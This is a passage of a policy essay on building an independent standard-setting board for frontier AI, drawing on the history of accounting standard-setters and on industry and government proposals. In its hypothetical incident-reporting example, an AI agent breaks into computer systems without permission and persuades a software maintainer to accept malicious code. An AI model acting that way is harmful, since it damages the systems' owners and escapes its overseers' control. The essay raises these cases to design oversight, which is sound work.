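A compulsory fee moves the pressure from companies to governments. In 2025, House Republicans drafted a spending bill that would have withheld the FASB's fee unless the board withdrew a rule on disclosing income taxes. The same year, SEC chair Paul Atkins pressed the IFRS Foundation to give the IASB stable funding and put the IASB's work ahead of sustainability standards. He warned that the SEC might otherwise reconsider letting foreign companies list in the United States without reconciling their accounts to American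 rules. Atkins had a legitimate interest in how well the foundation funded accounting standards, but he was also using access to American markets to influence its priorities.

An AI board would also be harder to fund because so few companies would pay for it, whereas thousands of listed companies share the FASB's fee. If the board cost $60 million a year and three developers gave $20 million each, it would lose a third of its income if one withdrew. A compulsory levy on ten developers would prevent that, but if the levy were based on revenue, the largest developer might pay 40 per cent of it and would expect lawmakers to listen to its complaints. Extending the levy to cloud providers and large business customers would reduce any one company's share. A reserve worth two years' spending would help the board survive a dispute.

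The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that no AI company's money should influence the standards, and compares industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. This is stricter than the practice in accounting, where companies fund the FASB through a compulsory fee. Credit ratings had a different problem, because issuers could switch agencies. The stricter rule would also leave the Board dependent on annual legislative votes or on philanthropists, some of whom have strong views about AI risk or investments in developers. A broad, compulsory levy seems better, provided that the payers cannot choose between rival standard-setters.

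### Who can dismiss the members

The power to dismiss members can undo a careful appointment process. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the two layers of protection against removal that Congress had given PCAOB members, and the SEC can now dismiss them at will. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021, and his successor left in 2025 after the SEC's chair asked her to resign. Both departures came soon after a new president took office. Such changes may not harm an enforcement agency, since voters can reasonably want stricter or milder enforcement, but the way a test score is calculated should not depend on who is president.

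Official statistics face the same danger inside government. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures, which he claimed without evidence were rigged. Some readers will wonder whether her successors have altered the figures, even if they never do.

An AI board's trustees should be able to dismiss a member only for misconduct or neglect, and members' terms should overlap so that no government can replace everyone at once. Governments would still need some control. A legislature could refuse to use a standard, or require a different measure under its own name, as long as it did so publicly and left the board's version published. Readers could then see which changes came from the board's research and which from politics.

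If one government appointed the trustees, others would have less reason to trust the figures. The IFRS Foundation draws its trustees from different regions, and a monitoring board of public authorities approves them. An AI body could copy this arrangement and include seats for countries that use frontier models but do not build them. TechCentral, a South African news site, objects that current American plans give African governments no voice in a body that could decide which models reach their markets.

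### The companies' proposals

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Industry would fund it, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. A federal agency, such as the Commerce or Treasury Department, would supervise it and hold a final veto. The FARO would maintain a collection of standards and benchmarks, and verify that developers follow them before releasing a frontier model. Google argues that industry funding would let the FARO pay market salaries, which matters because few people can do the work.

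Google lists several existing bodies as models, but they have little in common. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes compulsory rules for the power grid and is overseen by a federal energy commission. The American Medical Association is a professional association with voluntary membership, and state boards license doctors. Lawmakers would have to choose which model to follow.

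The FARO would begin with yearly "procedural" audits of whether each developer had followed its own safety framework. These would catch broken promises, but a developer that had promised little would easily pass. Google also wants auditors to work from fixed sets of documents and companies to have a chance to address the findings before the report is final. The final reports would go to the FARO in confidence.

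Financial auditors also let companies correct mistakes, because readers want the right figures. With AI, readers would want to know that a safeguard failed in March even if it worked again in April, and under Google's plan they might never find out. Google supports public safety frameworks and incident reporting, but a FARO on these terms would be more useful to supervisors than to outsiders.

Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* raises the different objection that Google's categories would shape what lawmakers pay attention to, because Google would give catastrophic risks at the frontier a special regulator and leave most other harms to existing law. A company is entitled to propose such a division. The problem is that Google would also let either a federal standards agency or the FARO later replace the initial computing threshold with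 a test of dangerous capabilities. If the FARO did so, a body with industry directors would decide which companies have to join.

Hassabis made a similar proposal in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He ran Google's AI work at the time, but stepped down in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Under his proposal, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being sold in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wants most board members to be independent, including winners of the Turing Award for computing.

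Hassabis's proposal handles some of the measurement problems well. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, retire those that had become too easy, and eventually write its own secret questions. But it would also decide which models count as frontier models, run the tests and apparently set the pass mark. If the risks became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among developers. These are some of the largest policy decisions in AI, and the body making them would get most of its money from the companies.

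His plan could fit the model mandate if two powers moved to the government, which would define who must submit a model and what result it must achieve. The body would supply the measurements. This division might also have helped in June, when, according to TechCentral, the US commerce secretary placed two Anthropic models under export controls after researchers got past a safeguard. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and complained that the negotiation had no rules or protocol. A published test would have given both sides a figure to argue from, although the government could still have imposed the controls.

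Washington considered putting such a body under the SEC. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) overstates the SEC's position by describing it as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Federal law also lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approve and supervise the body that sets rules for the power grid. An AI body would probably need a new law whichever agency supervised it, so Congress could choose an agency that has some AI expertise.

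The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies now intended to go ahead without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that a draft White House order had not won enough support inside the administration. In late September the companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

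According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The companies modelled SAFA on FINRA, but these functions are closer to those of the FASB and the PCAOB. Writing rules for incident reports, in particular, is what a disclosure standard-setter should do.

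SAFA's weakness is its limited independence, since the companies that will follow its standards are choosing its first leaders. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden. The possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who according to the Chinese report sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's testing centre. He may be an excellent choice, but the FASB would ask him to give up both positions first.

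### A federal agency, or bodies that already exist

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman agree on much else, including outside testing before release. An agency could set a pass mark with more legitimacy than a private body, because elected politicians are responsible for it, but Congress would have to authorize it. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from November, notes that several bipartisan bills would require audits or testing before release, but none has yet become law.

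The FAA also shows that an agency doesn't have to write every technical standard. It accepts a standard for aircraft software from RTCA, a private non-profit, but decides itself whether an aircraft may fly. However, it has relied heavily on manufacturers' own employees for certification work, and investigators criticised this after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Even a publicly owned agency needs enough staff to check what companies tell it.

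The United States and the UK already have government institutes that test frontier models. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, and the UK's is AISI. Neither can ban a model, which partly separates their measurements from policy, and neither depends on developers for its budget. They can also handle secret information about weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that a private body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies, and would soon produce findings that governments wanted to classify.

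The institutes have other limits as standard-setters. Developers generally give them access by agreement, so an institute that publishes an embarrassing result may worry about losing access to the next model. ETV Bharat reports doubts in the industry about whether CAISI has enough expertise and money. Those doubts serve the interests of companies that plan a body of their own, but a government could address them by paying for more staff. A foreign government might also hesitate to adopt a measure that CAISI could change on a minister's instructions. Publishing the institutes' methods and letting an independent board adopt or reject them would ease some of that concern.

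Other countries are dividing the work in a similar way. Piper Alderman reports that Australia plans a new regulator to enforce its rules, while its AI Safety Institute supplies technical expertise. According to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026), a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator planned to accredit private testing firms from the third quarter, much as the PCAOB registers auditors.

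The United States also has committees that write technical standards by consensus, such as INCITS, which covers information technology and is accredited by the American National Standards Institute. A standard on frontier AI risk would fit its usual work. Accreditation requires open participation and a balance of interests, so three companies could not write the rules by themselves. But the experts on such committees usually keep their jobs, and their employers pay for their time, as with the FASB's predecessors. Large companies can send people to every meeting, which a university department or a charity rarely can. A consensus committee could supply good drafts, and an independent board could decide which to adopt.

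| Design | Who would write the measures | Who would set the pass mark | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | The FARO, with federal experts | The FARO | Supervision and a veto |
| Hassabis's body | The body itself | The body itself | Federal supervision |
| SAFA | SAFA | Not announced | None planned |
| Amodei's agency | The agency, unless it adopts outside standards | The agency | Full control |
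| CAISI and AISI today | Each institute, for its own tests | Neither | Each is part of a government |

None of the new bodies would hand its measurements to a separate authority that decides what is safe enough. CAISI and AISI come closer, but neither can require developers to use its methods.

### The cartel objection and antitrust law

The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere has since joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a pledge to follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta have not signed the pledge.

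Gomez has an interest as a smaller competitor, but his worry is sound. A testing programme that costs $5 million a year would take 5 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million, but only 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, might also face tests that assume a company can monitor its users. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are below the frontier, which would help most small developers but not a company that is just catching up with the leaders.

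Restricting the Board to measurement would partly answer the objection, because a body that sets no pass mark cannot keep a rival off the market. But the Board could still choose tests that suit its founders' models. Gomez's concern is therefore a reason to keep developers out of the appointment process and to let small companies comment on a standard without paying for membership.

Meta and Nvidia have resisted for different reasons. ETV Bharat reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips for training AI models, calls the warnings of human extinction irresponsible and unscientific. According to the Chinese report on SAFA, the White House order stalled after both men publicly opposed it.

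Zuckerberg's position is a stronger argument against a shared pass mark than against shared measures. Companies all calculate their debts under the same rules, yet each remains responsible for its own. Huang may be right that some predictions go beyond the evidence. If so, he should welcome better measurements, which could show that the danger is smaller than his critics think.

Meta and Nvidia have accepted a looser arrangement by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX also signed. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards. Each company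 sets its own standards, so clean audits at two companies could mean quite different things.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator whom TechCentral quotes, has argued that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments accept the companies' offer to help set standards, but include civil society and make the results binding. Wheeler is right that somebody must enforce a standard, but it doesn't have to be the body that sets it. The SEC, for example, enforces the standards set by the FASB.

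Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, already puts some limits on a body like SAFA. American courts usually allow competitors to set technical standards together, because common standards can benefit buyers, but they punish companies that misuse the process. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1982, an official of a company that made boiler safety devices helped run a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He used that role to obtain a letter suggesting that a rival's product was unsafe, and his company's sales staff showed it to customers. The Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing from the scheme.

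Congress reduced this risk in 2004 for standards organisations that follow open and balanced procedures. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards against the harm to competition, and an organisation that has notified the authorities pays at most the actual damages rather than triple. The protection does not cover the companies that take part. SAFA might qualify if it opened its process to rivals and users, but three developers meeting in private would have a much weaker defence.

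An agreement to slow development would carry far more antitrust risk than a common test. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court left it to Congress to change the law if competition threatened public safety. A developer could make a stronger case today by citing real incidents, but a court might still reject it. Companies that want a coordinated slowdown should ask a government to order one or Congress to permit it. The standard-setter could then supply the measurements without joining the agreement.

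## Issuing a standard and withstanding political pressure

Even a board with independent members and a secure income has to get its standards past the companies that must follow them. Accounting boards rely on due process, a published set of steps, including public comment, that they must complete before issuing a standard. These steps give opponents a hearing and the board a record it can defend. Opponents have still often appealed to authorities above the board. *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Zeff, 2025) describes 35 campaigns since the 1940s against proposed standards, usually by companies, trade associations or governments that backed their case with an open or implied threat. They typically claimed that the standard would harm the economy.

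### How the boards make a standard

The FASB and the IASB work in much the same way. Bielstein's (2010) presentation on the FASB lists these steps: an agenda decision, a discussion document, an exposure draft (the full text of the proposed standard), public comment, further debate and the final standard. The IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026) sets the IASB's minimum times.

| Step | Time at the IASB | What it protects |
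|---|---|---|
| Agenda decision, by majority vote in public | Consultation on the whole work plan at least every five years | Outsiders' chance to point out what the board is neglecting |
| Research, usually with a discussion paper | Normally 120 days for comment | The board, from committing itself before it understands the problem |
| Exposure draft | Normally at least 120 days for comment | Companies and users, who can find faults before the rule binds anyone |
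| Debate, and a second draft if the first changes fundamentally | Normally at least 90 days for a second draft | Commenters, from a final rule they never saw |
| Vote, by eight members of a board of up to 13, or nine of 14 | After the debate ends | Everyone, from a rule that a bare majority could soon reverse |
| Published reasons, expected effects and dissents | With the standard | Later readers, who can check the board's reasoning |
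| Review of the standard in use | Normally begins within five years of the effective date | Users, from mistakes that appear only in practice |

The two comment periods alone take 240 days. Major standards usually take years, because staff must do research and the board must settle its disagreements. Even so, EFRAG (2025), the European advisory group, finds the comment periods too short for complex standards. It struggles to recruit companies to try out a draft in time, and wants the IASB to be able to allow up to 360 days.

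The FASB often moves faster. MyEducator's textbook chapter *Development of Accounting Standards* gives the board's comment period as 60 days, or longer for a major topic, and CFO Dive reports that the board allowed 90 days for a package of more than 30 minor corrections. A standard then needs four of the board's seven votes. Until 2013 the chair alone set the agenda, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *New agenda process seeks transparency for FASB, GASB* (2013). A majority of the board now decides, so the chair can no longer keep a project off the agenda without having to argue against it.

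Most comment letters come from people who stand to lose from a new rule. A company knows what the rule will cost it, whereas each investor gains only a little from better accounts and has no reason to spend a week on a letter. The IASB therefore seeks out investors through surveys and meetings. It also weighs the evidence in each letter rather than just counting the letters on each side.

Other rules make private deals harder. When the IASB has 14 members, six can block a standard, so no more than five may meet privately to discuss one. A committee of trustees checks that the board has followed its procedures, but may not review its technical decisions. Members who dissent must vote against the whole document and publish their reasons, so they cannot support a standard while rejecting a part that a former employer dislikes.

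### A tax credit and an energy shortage

The Corridor Business Journal's *Expert to discuss how politics sway accounting standards* reports that Zeff considers the investment tax credit the classic case of political interference. In 1962 Congress let companies subtract 7 per cent of the cost of most new machinery from their tax bills, so buying a $1 million machine saved a company $70,000. The Accounting Principles Board, the FASB's predecessor, wanted companies to spread that saving over the machine's life, so a machine that lasted ten years would add $7,000 a year to profit. Many companies wanted to report the full $70,000 in the first year.

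Opponents said that spreading the credit would weaken the incentive to invest. A company saved the same amount of tax either way, so this could be true only if managers cared more about reported profit than about cash, as some probably did. The SEC allowed both methods, and the board gave in. The board tried again in 1967 but retreated when the Treasury objected.

The Accounting Principles Board made a last attempt to require a single method of reporting the investment tax credit in 1971, when Congress was reviving the credit, and this time the SEC supported the board. Companies and the Treasury took the dispute to Congress, which wrote into the Revenue Act of 1971 that nobody could require a company to use a particular method.

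The FASB, which took over in 1973, soon had a similar fight over oil accounting. Suppose a company drills five wells for $10 million each and finds oil in one. Under the "successful efforts" method, it records the $40 million spent on the dry wells as an expense and keeps the $10 million well as an asset. Under the "full cost" method, it treats all $50 million as the cost of finding the oil and charges it against profit gradually as the oil comes out. In December 1977 the FASB required every company to use successful efforts.

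Smaller exploration companies, many of which used full cost accounting, said the rule would make their profits look lower and more erratic. They argued that they would then struggle to raise money and would drill less, when the country was worried about its energy supply. The Energy Department took their side, as did the Justice Department, which feared the rule would harm competition.

In August 1978 the SEC refused to enforce the rule and allowed both methods. Its reasons were technical as well as political. Neither method shows the value of the oil in the ground, which may be what an investor most wants to know, and the SEC hoped to develop a third method that would. The FASB suspended its requirement in February 1979. The SEC abandoned the third method in 1981 because the estimates were too unreliable, and American oil companies can still choose between the other two.

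### Stock options, twice

A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a price fixed today. If the share price is $50 when the company grants the option and $80 when the employee uses it, she gains $30 a share. Under the rules of the early 1990s, a company that granted options at the current share price usually recorded no expense. The FASB took up the problem in 1984, and in 1993 it proposed that companies estimate the value of options when they grant them and report that value as an expense. A company that granted a million options worth $15 each would report a $15 million expense, spread over the years in which employees earned them.

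Technology companies led the opposition. They said that nobody could value the options reliably and that young companies would look unprofitable, fail to raise capital and lose their only way to pay good engineers. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging the FASB to drop the plan. The resolution had no legal force, but Senator Joseph Lieberman had also introduced a bill that would have required the SEC to approve every new accounting standard.

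The board backed down that December. Its 1995 standard encouraged companies to report options as an expense but let them put the estimate in a note to the accounts instead. In its published reasons, the board admitted that the dispute had come to threaten private standard-setting, so readers could see that it had not changed its mind about the accounting.

After Enron and other scandals, the FASB tried again to make companies record stock options as an expense. Hundreds of companies had begun to do so voluntarily, and in February 2004 the IASB made it compulsory under its own rules. David Dreier, a California congressman who sponsored a bill against the FASB's plan, insisted that options were a matter of public policy and not of accounting. In July 2004 the House voted 312 to 111 to limit the expense to options held by a company's chief executive and its four other best-paid executives. Companies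 would value those options as if the share price never fluctuated, which makes an option look much cheaper than it is. The Senate never passed the bill, the SEC supported the FASB, and the FASB issued its standard in December.

### Fair value in the banking crisis

Banks report the securities they hold for trading at fair value, so a fall in the market price immediately reduces their profit. In 2008 many of the markets for these securities almost stopped working, and prices fell well below what banks expected to collect if they kept the securities. Banks and several governments argued that reporting such prices used up the banks' capital and forced them to sell more securities, which pushed prices down further. Some economists agreed that this spiral was a real danger, while others thought the prices reflected losses the banks did not want to admit.

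European leaders also complained that American rules let banks move securities out of the fair-value category in rare cases, while the IASB's did not. The European Commission had adopted only part of the IASB's standard, IAS 39, into EU law, and it threatened to change the rule there on its own. On October 13, 2008, with its trustees' consent, the IASB issued an amendment without public comment. The amendment let banks reclassify some securities, stop charging further falls in their price against profit, and backdate the change to July 1. A bank whose security had fallen from €100 in July to €80 in September could reclassify it at its July value and never report the €20 loss.

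In a 2011 study of 219 European banks, accounting researcher Peter Fiechter found that about a third had used the option. These banks avoided substantial losses and reported higher returns and more capital than they otherwise would have. Deutsche Bank, for example, avoided more than €800 million in write-downs in the third quarter of 2008 and reported a pre-tax profit of less than €100 million.

The amendment required banks to disclose the value of the reclassified securities and the losses they would have reported without reclassifying them, so a careful reader could undo the change. But in a larger international sample, Jannis Bischof, Ulf Brüggemann and Holger Daske found that most banks that reclassified securities did not fully comply with the disclosure rules.

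At a House hearing on March 12, 2009, members of both parties told Robert Herz, the chair of the FASB, to change the rules within weeks or Congress would. The board published two proposals five days later, allowed about two weeks for comment and approved them on April 2. One gave guidance on valuing securities when trading had dried up. The other changed how banks reported losses on certain debt securities they did not intend to sell. Only the part of the loss that came from the borrower's expected failure to pay would reduce profit, and the bank would report the rest separately. Two of the five board members voted against the second change.

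The FASB preserved more of its standard than the IASB did, because the securities remained on the balance sheet at fair value and the public had at least a short time to object. But its members still had to decide a difficult question on a schedule that politicians had set.

### The tax disclosures of 2023

The latest fight in Congress is over what companies must disclose about the taxes they pay. The FASB first proposed expanding these disclosures in 2016, according to *FACT Calls on Lawmakers to Drop Harmful Rider* by the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax secrecy. Thomson Reuters' *Accountants' New Warning* traces the final version to discussions with investors that began in 2021. The board approved it unanimously in August 2023 and issued it in December. Companies must now name each country or state that receives at least 5 per cent of their income tax payments.

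The main objection was that foreign rivals would learn about American companies' operations and tax strategies. Fifteen Republican members of the House gave this warning in 2023, CFO Dive reports. The House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-236* adds that the rule harms investors and conflicts with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that the FASB failed to study the costs and benefits independently and thoroughly.

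The committee included the threat to the board's budget in a bill it approved by 35 votes to 28 (ExecutiveGov, *House Advances FY2026 Spending Bill, Cuts IT Modernization Funds*). House and Senate negotiators then removed the threat, and House Republicans left it out of their next draft in April 2026 (Flook and Leddy, 2026, *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2026*, which explains the final law, directs agencies to follow the House report except where its own text differs. The House report's instruction to the FASB to withdraw the rule may therefore still formally stand, but such reports are not law and the FASB is not a federal agency.

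The board's chair, Richard Jones, declined to speculate when a reporter asked whether the board might withdraw the rule under serious pressure. He said the standard was final and companies were about to use it. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, compared the dispute to the one over stock options but told CFO Dive that the new threat was "unprecedented". That may be too strong, since Lieberman's bill would have ended the board's independence on every standard, not just one.

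### Why some standards survived

The outcomes of these disputes depended mainly on whether anyone with the legal power to overturn a standard was willing to use it. The SEC refused to enforce the oil rule, and Congress legislated against the tax-credit rule. But in 2004 the Senate would not follow the House, and in the tax dispute House negotiators dropped their own committee's threat. Careful procedure did not decide the outcomes, since the FASB worked on stock options for ten years before it retreated in 1994.

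Support from investors also helped both surviving standards, and in 2004 investors could point to companies that had hidden their troubles from shareholders. The compulsory fee, which FASB chair Leslie Seidman (2012) later called independent and stable, meant that technology companies could no longer threaten to stop contributing.

Timing favoured the defenders in both cases. By 2004 a company that opposed reporting options as an expense had to explain why its rivals could do it. By late 2025 companies had already collected much of the tax data, and Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Income Tax Disclosure Deadline Nears Amid GOP Pushback* quotes an academic saying that opponents usually mobilise while a standard is still a proposal. In a banking crisis, by contrast, delay helps the opponents' case because another bank may fail with each week of argument.

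These are a few famous disputes, so they can't show how often boards win. They also leave out standards that a board weakened early because it expected opposition, which may be the most common way boards lose to political pressure.

### Was this democratic control?

Dreier's objection is serious because nobody elects the FASB, yet the SEC gives its standards the force of law, using power granted by Congress. If a rule might deepen a banking crisis, elected politicians should be able to stop it. The boards are also badly placed to weigh such dangers. The IFRS Foundation concedes in its handbook that the broad economic consequences of a new reporting rule are generally impossible to quantify.

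Even if standard setters are under political control, it is a separate question whether politicians should change the figures companies report. *Congress Holds the Power to Tax, Not to Decide Accounting Rules*, an opinion article from Bloomberg Government, distinguishes tax rules, which raise revenue and serve policy, from reporting rules, which let investors compare companies. To encourage investment in 1971, Congress could have increased the investment tax credit. To protect banks in 2008, supervisors could have temporarily let them operate with less capital while still requiring them to report their losses.

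The usual reply is that visible losses can start a panic, and that it would have been much harder to persuade voters to accept an open concession to the banks. The risk of panic is a real difficulty, but the likely resistance from voters is a reason to make politicians grant such concessions openly.

By that test, the 1971 law was legitimate, even though it made profits hard for investors to compare. Congress voted on it, and anyone who disliked the result knew whom to blame. In 1994, 2008 and 2009, politicians pressured a board until it changed the rule in its own name, so readers could no longer be sure which parts of the standard came from the board's judgement. Those episodes look more like failures to separate standard-setting from policy than democracy at work, although the FASB repaired some of the damage in 1995 by admitting why it had retreated.

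The tax disclosures are harder to judge. Whether a company's rivals may see where it pays tax is partly a question of confidentiality, and the model mandate for an AI board leaves such questions to the Authority. Congress could reasonably have passed a law to keep the details private. But members who threaten the board's whole budget to get rid of one rule also put all its other standards at risk.

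The IASB has a more orderly channel for political concerns. The public authorities on its monitoring board can refer an urgent technical matter to the IASB if they all agree. The IASB must then report, usually within 30 days, on how it is considering the matter, and must explain why if it declines to act. The authorities may not influence or challenge its decision. An AI board could offer the same channel to any government that uses its standards, and publish both the request and its answer. A government that still disagreed with the answer could legislate.

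### Keeping up with the models

The accounting timetable is far too slow for some AI measures. The leading score on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in the time that the IASB's two comment periods take. If a board proposed such a test in a discussion paper, the test might be nearly useless before comments closed on the exposure draft.

Test questions may last only a few months, but a requirement to disclose which safeguards were off can stay the same for years. The Board could put lasting rules through the full process and leave the test questions to a small technical panel. The ISSB does something similar for its industry-specific measures. A group of its members may draft changes, which the full board must ratify by the same large majority as any other standard (IFRS Foundation, 2026).

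The ISSB still allows the usual 120 days for comment on those changes, which would be too long for a test that models are about to master. An AI panel could allow 30 days for changes to a method. It could not publish secret test questions for comment, so the independent experts who check them would have to comment in the public's place.

When developers need a rule quickly, the Board could issue an interim standard, which takes effect after a short process and lapses on a fixed date. Because it will lapse, the Board can issue it before every detail is right. But the fixed date also lets opponents end the rule by delaying its replacement. The Board should therefore be able to extend an interim standard once, for up to six months, if it has already published a replacement for comment. The law should also keep the duty to report in force if the standard lapses. Developers would then have to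 describe incidents in their own words, which would be worse than using a common form but better than not reporting them.

Dissents would be especially useful while the science is unsettled. The IASB's all-or-nothing rule discourages members from objecting to every detail, but it would hide disagreements that readers of an AI standard need to know about. Suppose all nine members of the Board support a standard for measuring programming ability, but three think it should treat cheating as missing data rather than as failure. They should be able to vote for the standard and publish a separate opinion on that point. A developer's lawyers will quote the opinion when a result is inconvenient, but a government about to rely on the figure should know that a third of the Board would have calculated it differently.

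### Emergency amendments

Sometimes even an interim standard will need urgent repair. The IASB's present rules are stricter than its conduct in 2008. For a narrow and urgent matter, it may cut the comment period to 30 days with the consent of the trustees' oversight committee. It may go below 30 days only in exceptional circumstances, with the approval of at least 75 per cent of the trustees, and may never dispense with comment entirely. An AI board could adopt these limits and add protections against the other faults of the 2008 amendment:

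> The Board may amend a standard urgently only if new evidence shows that a measure or definition misrepresents what it describes. It shall publish the evidence, a draft and any request it received for the change, and allow at least ten days for comment. A comment period of less than 30 days requires the consent of three-quarters of the trustees. An urgent amendment requires a two-thirds vote of the Board and shall not apply to earlier periods. It lapses after one year unless the Board confirms it through the ordinary process. Until then, developers shall report results under both the old rule and the new one.

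In 2008 the IASB could have met the first condition, because there was a respectable argument that prices in a frozen market misrepresented what the securities were worth. However, banks could not have backdated the change, and they would have had to show both sets of figures together. Bischof and his colleagues found poor disclosure, which suggests that this last protection works only if somebody checks that companies comply.

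Publishing a draft might occasionally reveal a weakness to attackers before developers can fix it. In those cases, the Board could first consult government testers and outside experts in confidence, then publish the draft once the danger had passed. It should not be able to skip consultation just because a developer says the matter is sensitive.

### A timetable for one incident-reporting standard

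Suppose a legislature requires developers to report any incident in which an AI agent acts without permission on someone else's computer systems, including near misses. It names the victims, the regulator and safety researchers as the readers, and sets a 72-hour deadline for the first notice. The Board must define which events count and what each report must contain.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Board votes in public to take up the request |
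| 1–45 | Staff draft a form, and two teams use it separately to classify 20 past incidents |
| 45 | The Board publishes the draft and its reasons, with 30 days for comment |
| 75 | Comments close, and the Board begins its public debate |
| 105 | The Board votes and issues an interim standard with any dissents |
| 135 | Developers begin to report |
| 285 | The Board publishes a full draft based on 150 days of reports, with 120 days for comment |
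| 405 | Comments close |
| 495 | The Board votes on the permanent standard |
| 585 | The permanent standard takes effect and replaces the interim one |
| 680 | The interim standard would have lapsed by now without a replacement |
| 1,315 | Latest date for starting a review, two years after the permanent standard takes effect |

Developers would start reporting after about four and a half months. The permanent standard would still get a 120-day comment period, during which people could comment on real reports instead of guessing how the form would work. But developers may have to change their systems twice within 450 days, so the interim form should be short.

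The trial in the first 45 days would test whether the definitions work. If the two teams disagree about whether six of the 20 incidents qualify, developers will disagree too, and the Board should rewrite the definition before asking for comments.

The trial would also expose a problem with deciding when the 72-hour deadline starts. If a monitor flags strange traffic at noon on Monday and staff confirm a break-in at noon on Thursday, the deadline falls on Thursday if counted from the alert, but on Sunday if counted from confirmation. Counting from the alert would send the regulator many false alarms, while counting from confirmation would reward a developer for investigating slowly. A government that fears missed attacks more than wasted effort would prefer the alert, so under the model mandate the Board should explain the trade-off and refer the choice to the legislature.

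On day 230, an agent persuades the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The interim standard covers only agents that get into a system themselves, and developers disagree about whether this counts. The Board publishes an urgent amendment three days later, gets the trustees' consent to a ten-day comment period, and votes on day 245. Developers then report two incident totals, one under each definition, so that nobody mistakes the wider definition for a rise in incidents. The amendment would last until day 610, long enough for the permanent standard to take over.

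The hardest test may come earlier, during the debate over the interim standard. On day 90, a minister might write to the Board asking it to leave out near misses because they would make the country's largest developer look careless. The Board would publish the letter and reply that this is no reason to change a definition. The government could still ask the legislature to remove near misses from the legal duty, and defend that choice in public. The Board would keep its definition of a near miss, and other countries could continue to use it.

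## Giving a standard legal force

The Board's definition of a near miss would bind developers only because a statute requires them to report incidents. A standard-setter that cannot fine anyone needs another authority to give its standards legal force. Lawmakers can do this in at least seven ways, and the differences between them matter most when the standard changes.

Suppose the first edition of the Board's incident standard counts only cases in which an AI agent breaks into a computer system itself. A second edition, a year later, also counts cases in which the agent persuades a person to let its code in. A developer with 12 break-ins and 7 such cases of persuasion in a year would report 12 incidents under the first edition and 19 under the second. The way the law refers to the standard determines which figure is correct.

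### Promises

The weakest route is a public promise, which no developer has to make. In the United States, however, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, and breaking a public commitment can count as deception. A developer that promised to follow the first edition by name could keep reporting 12 incidents after the second edition took effect. If it had promised to follow "the Board's current standard", the figure of 12 would be misleading from that day.

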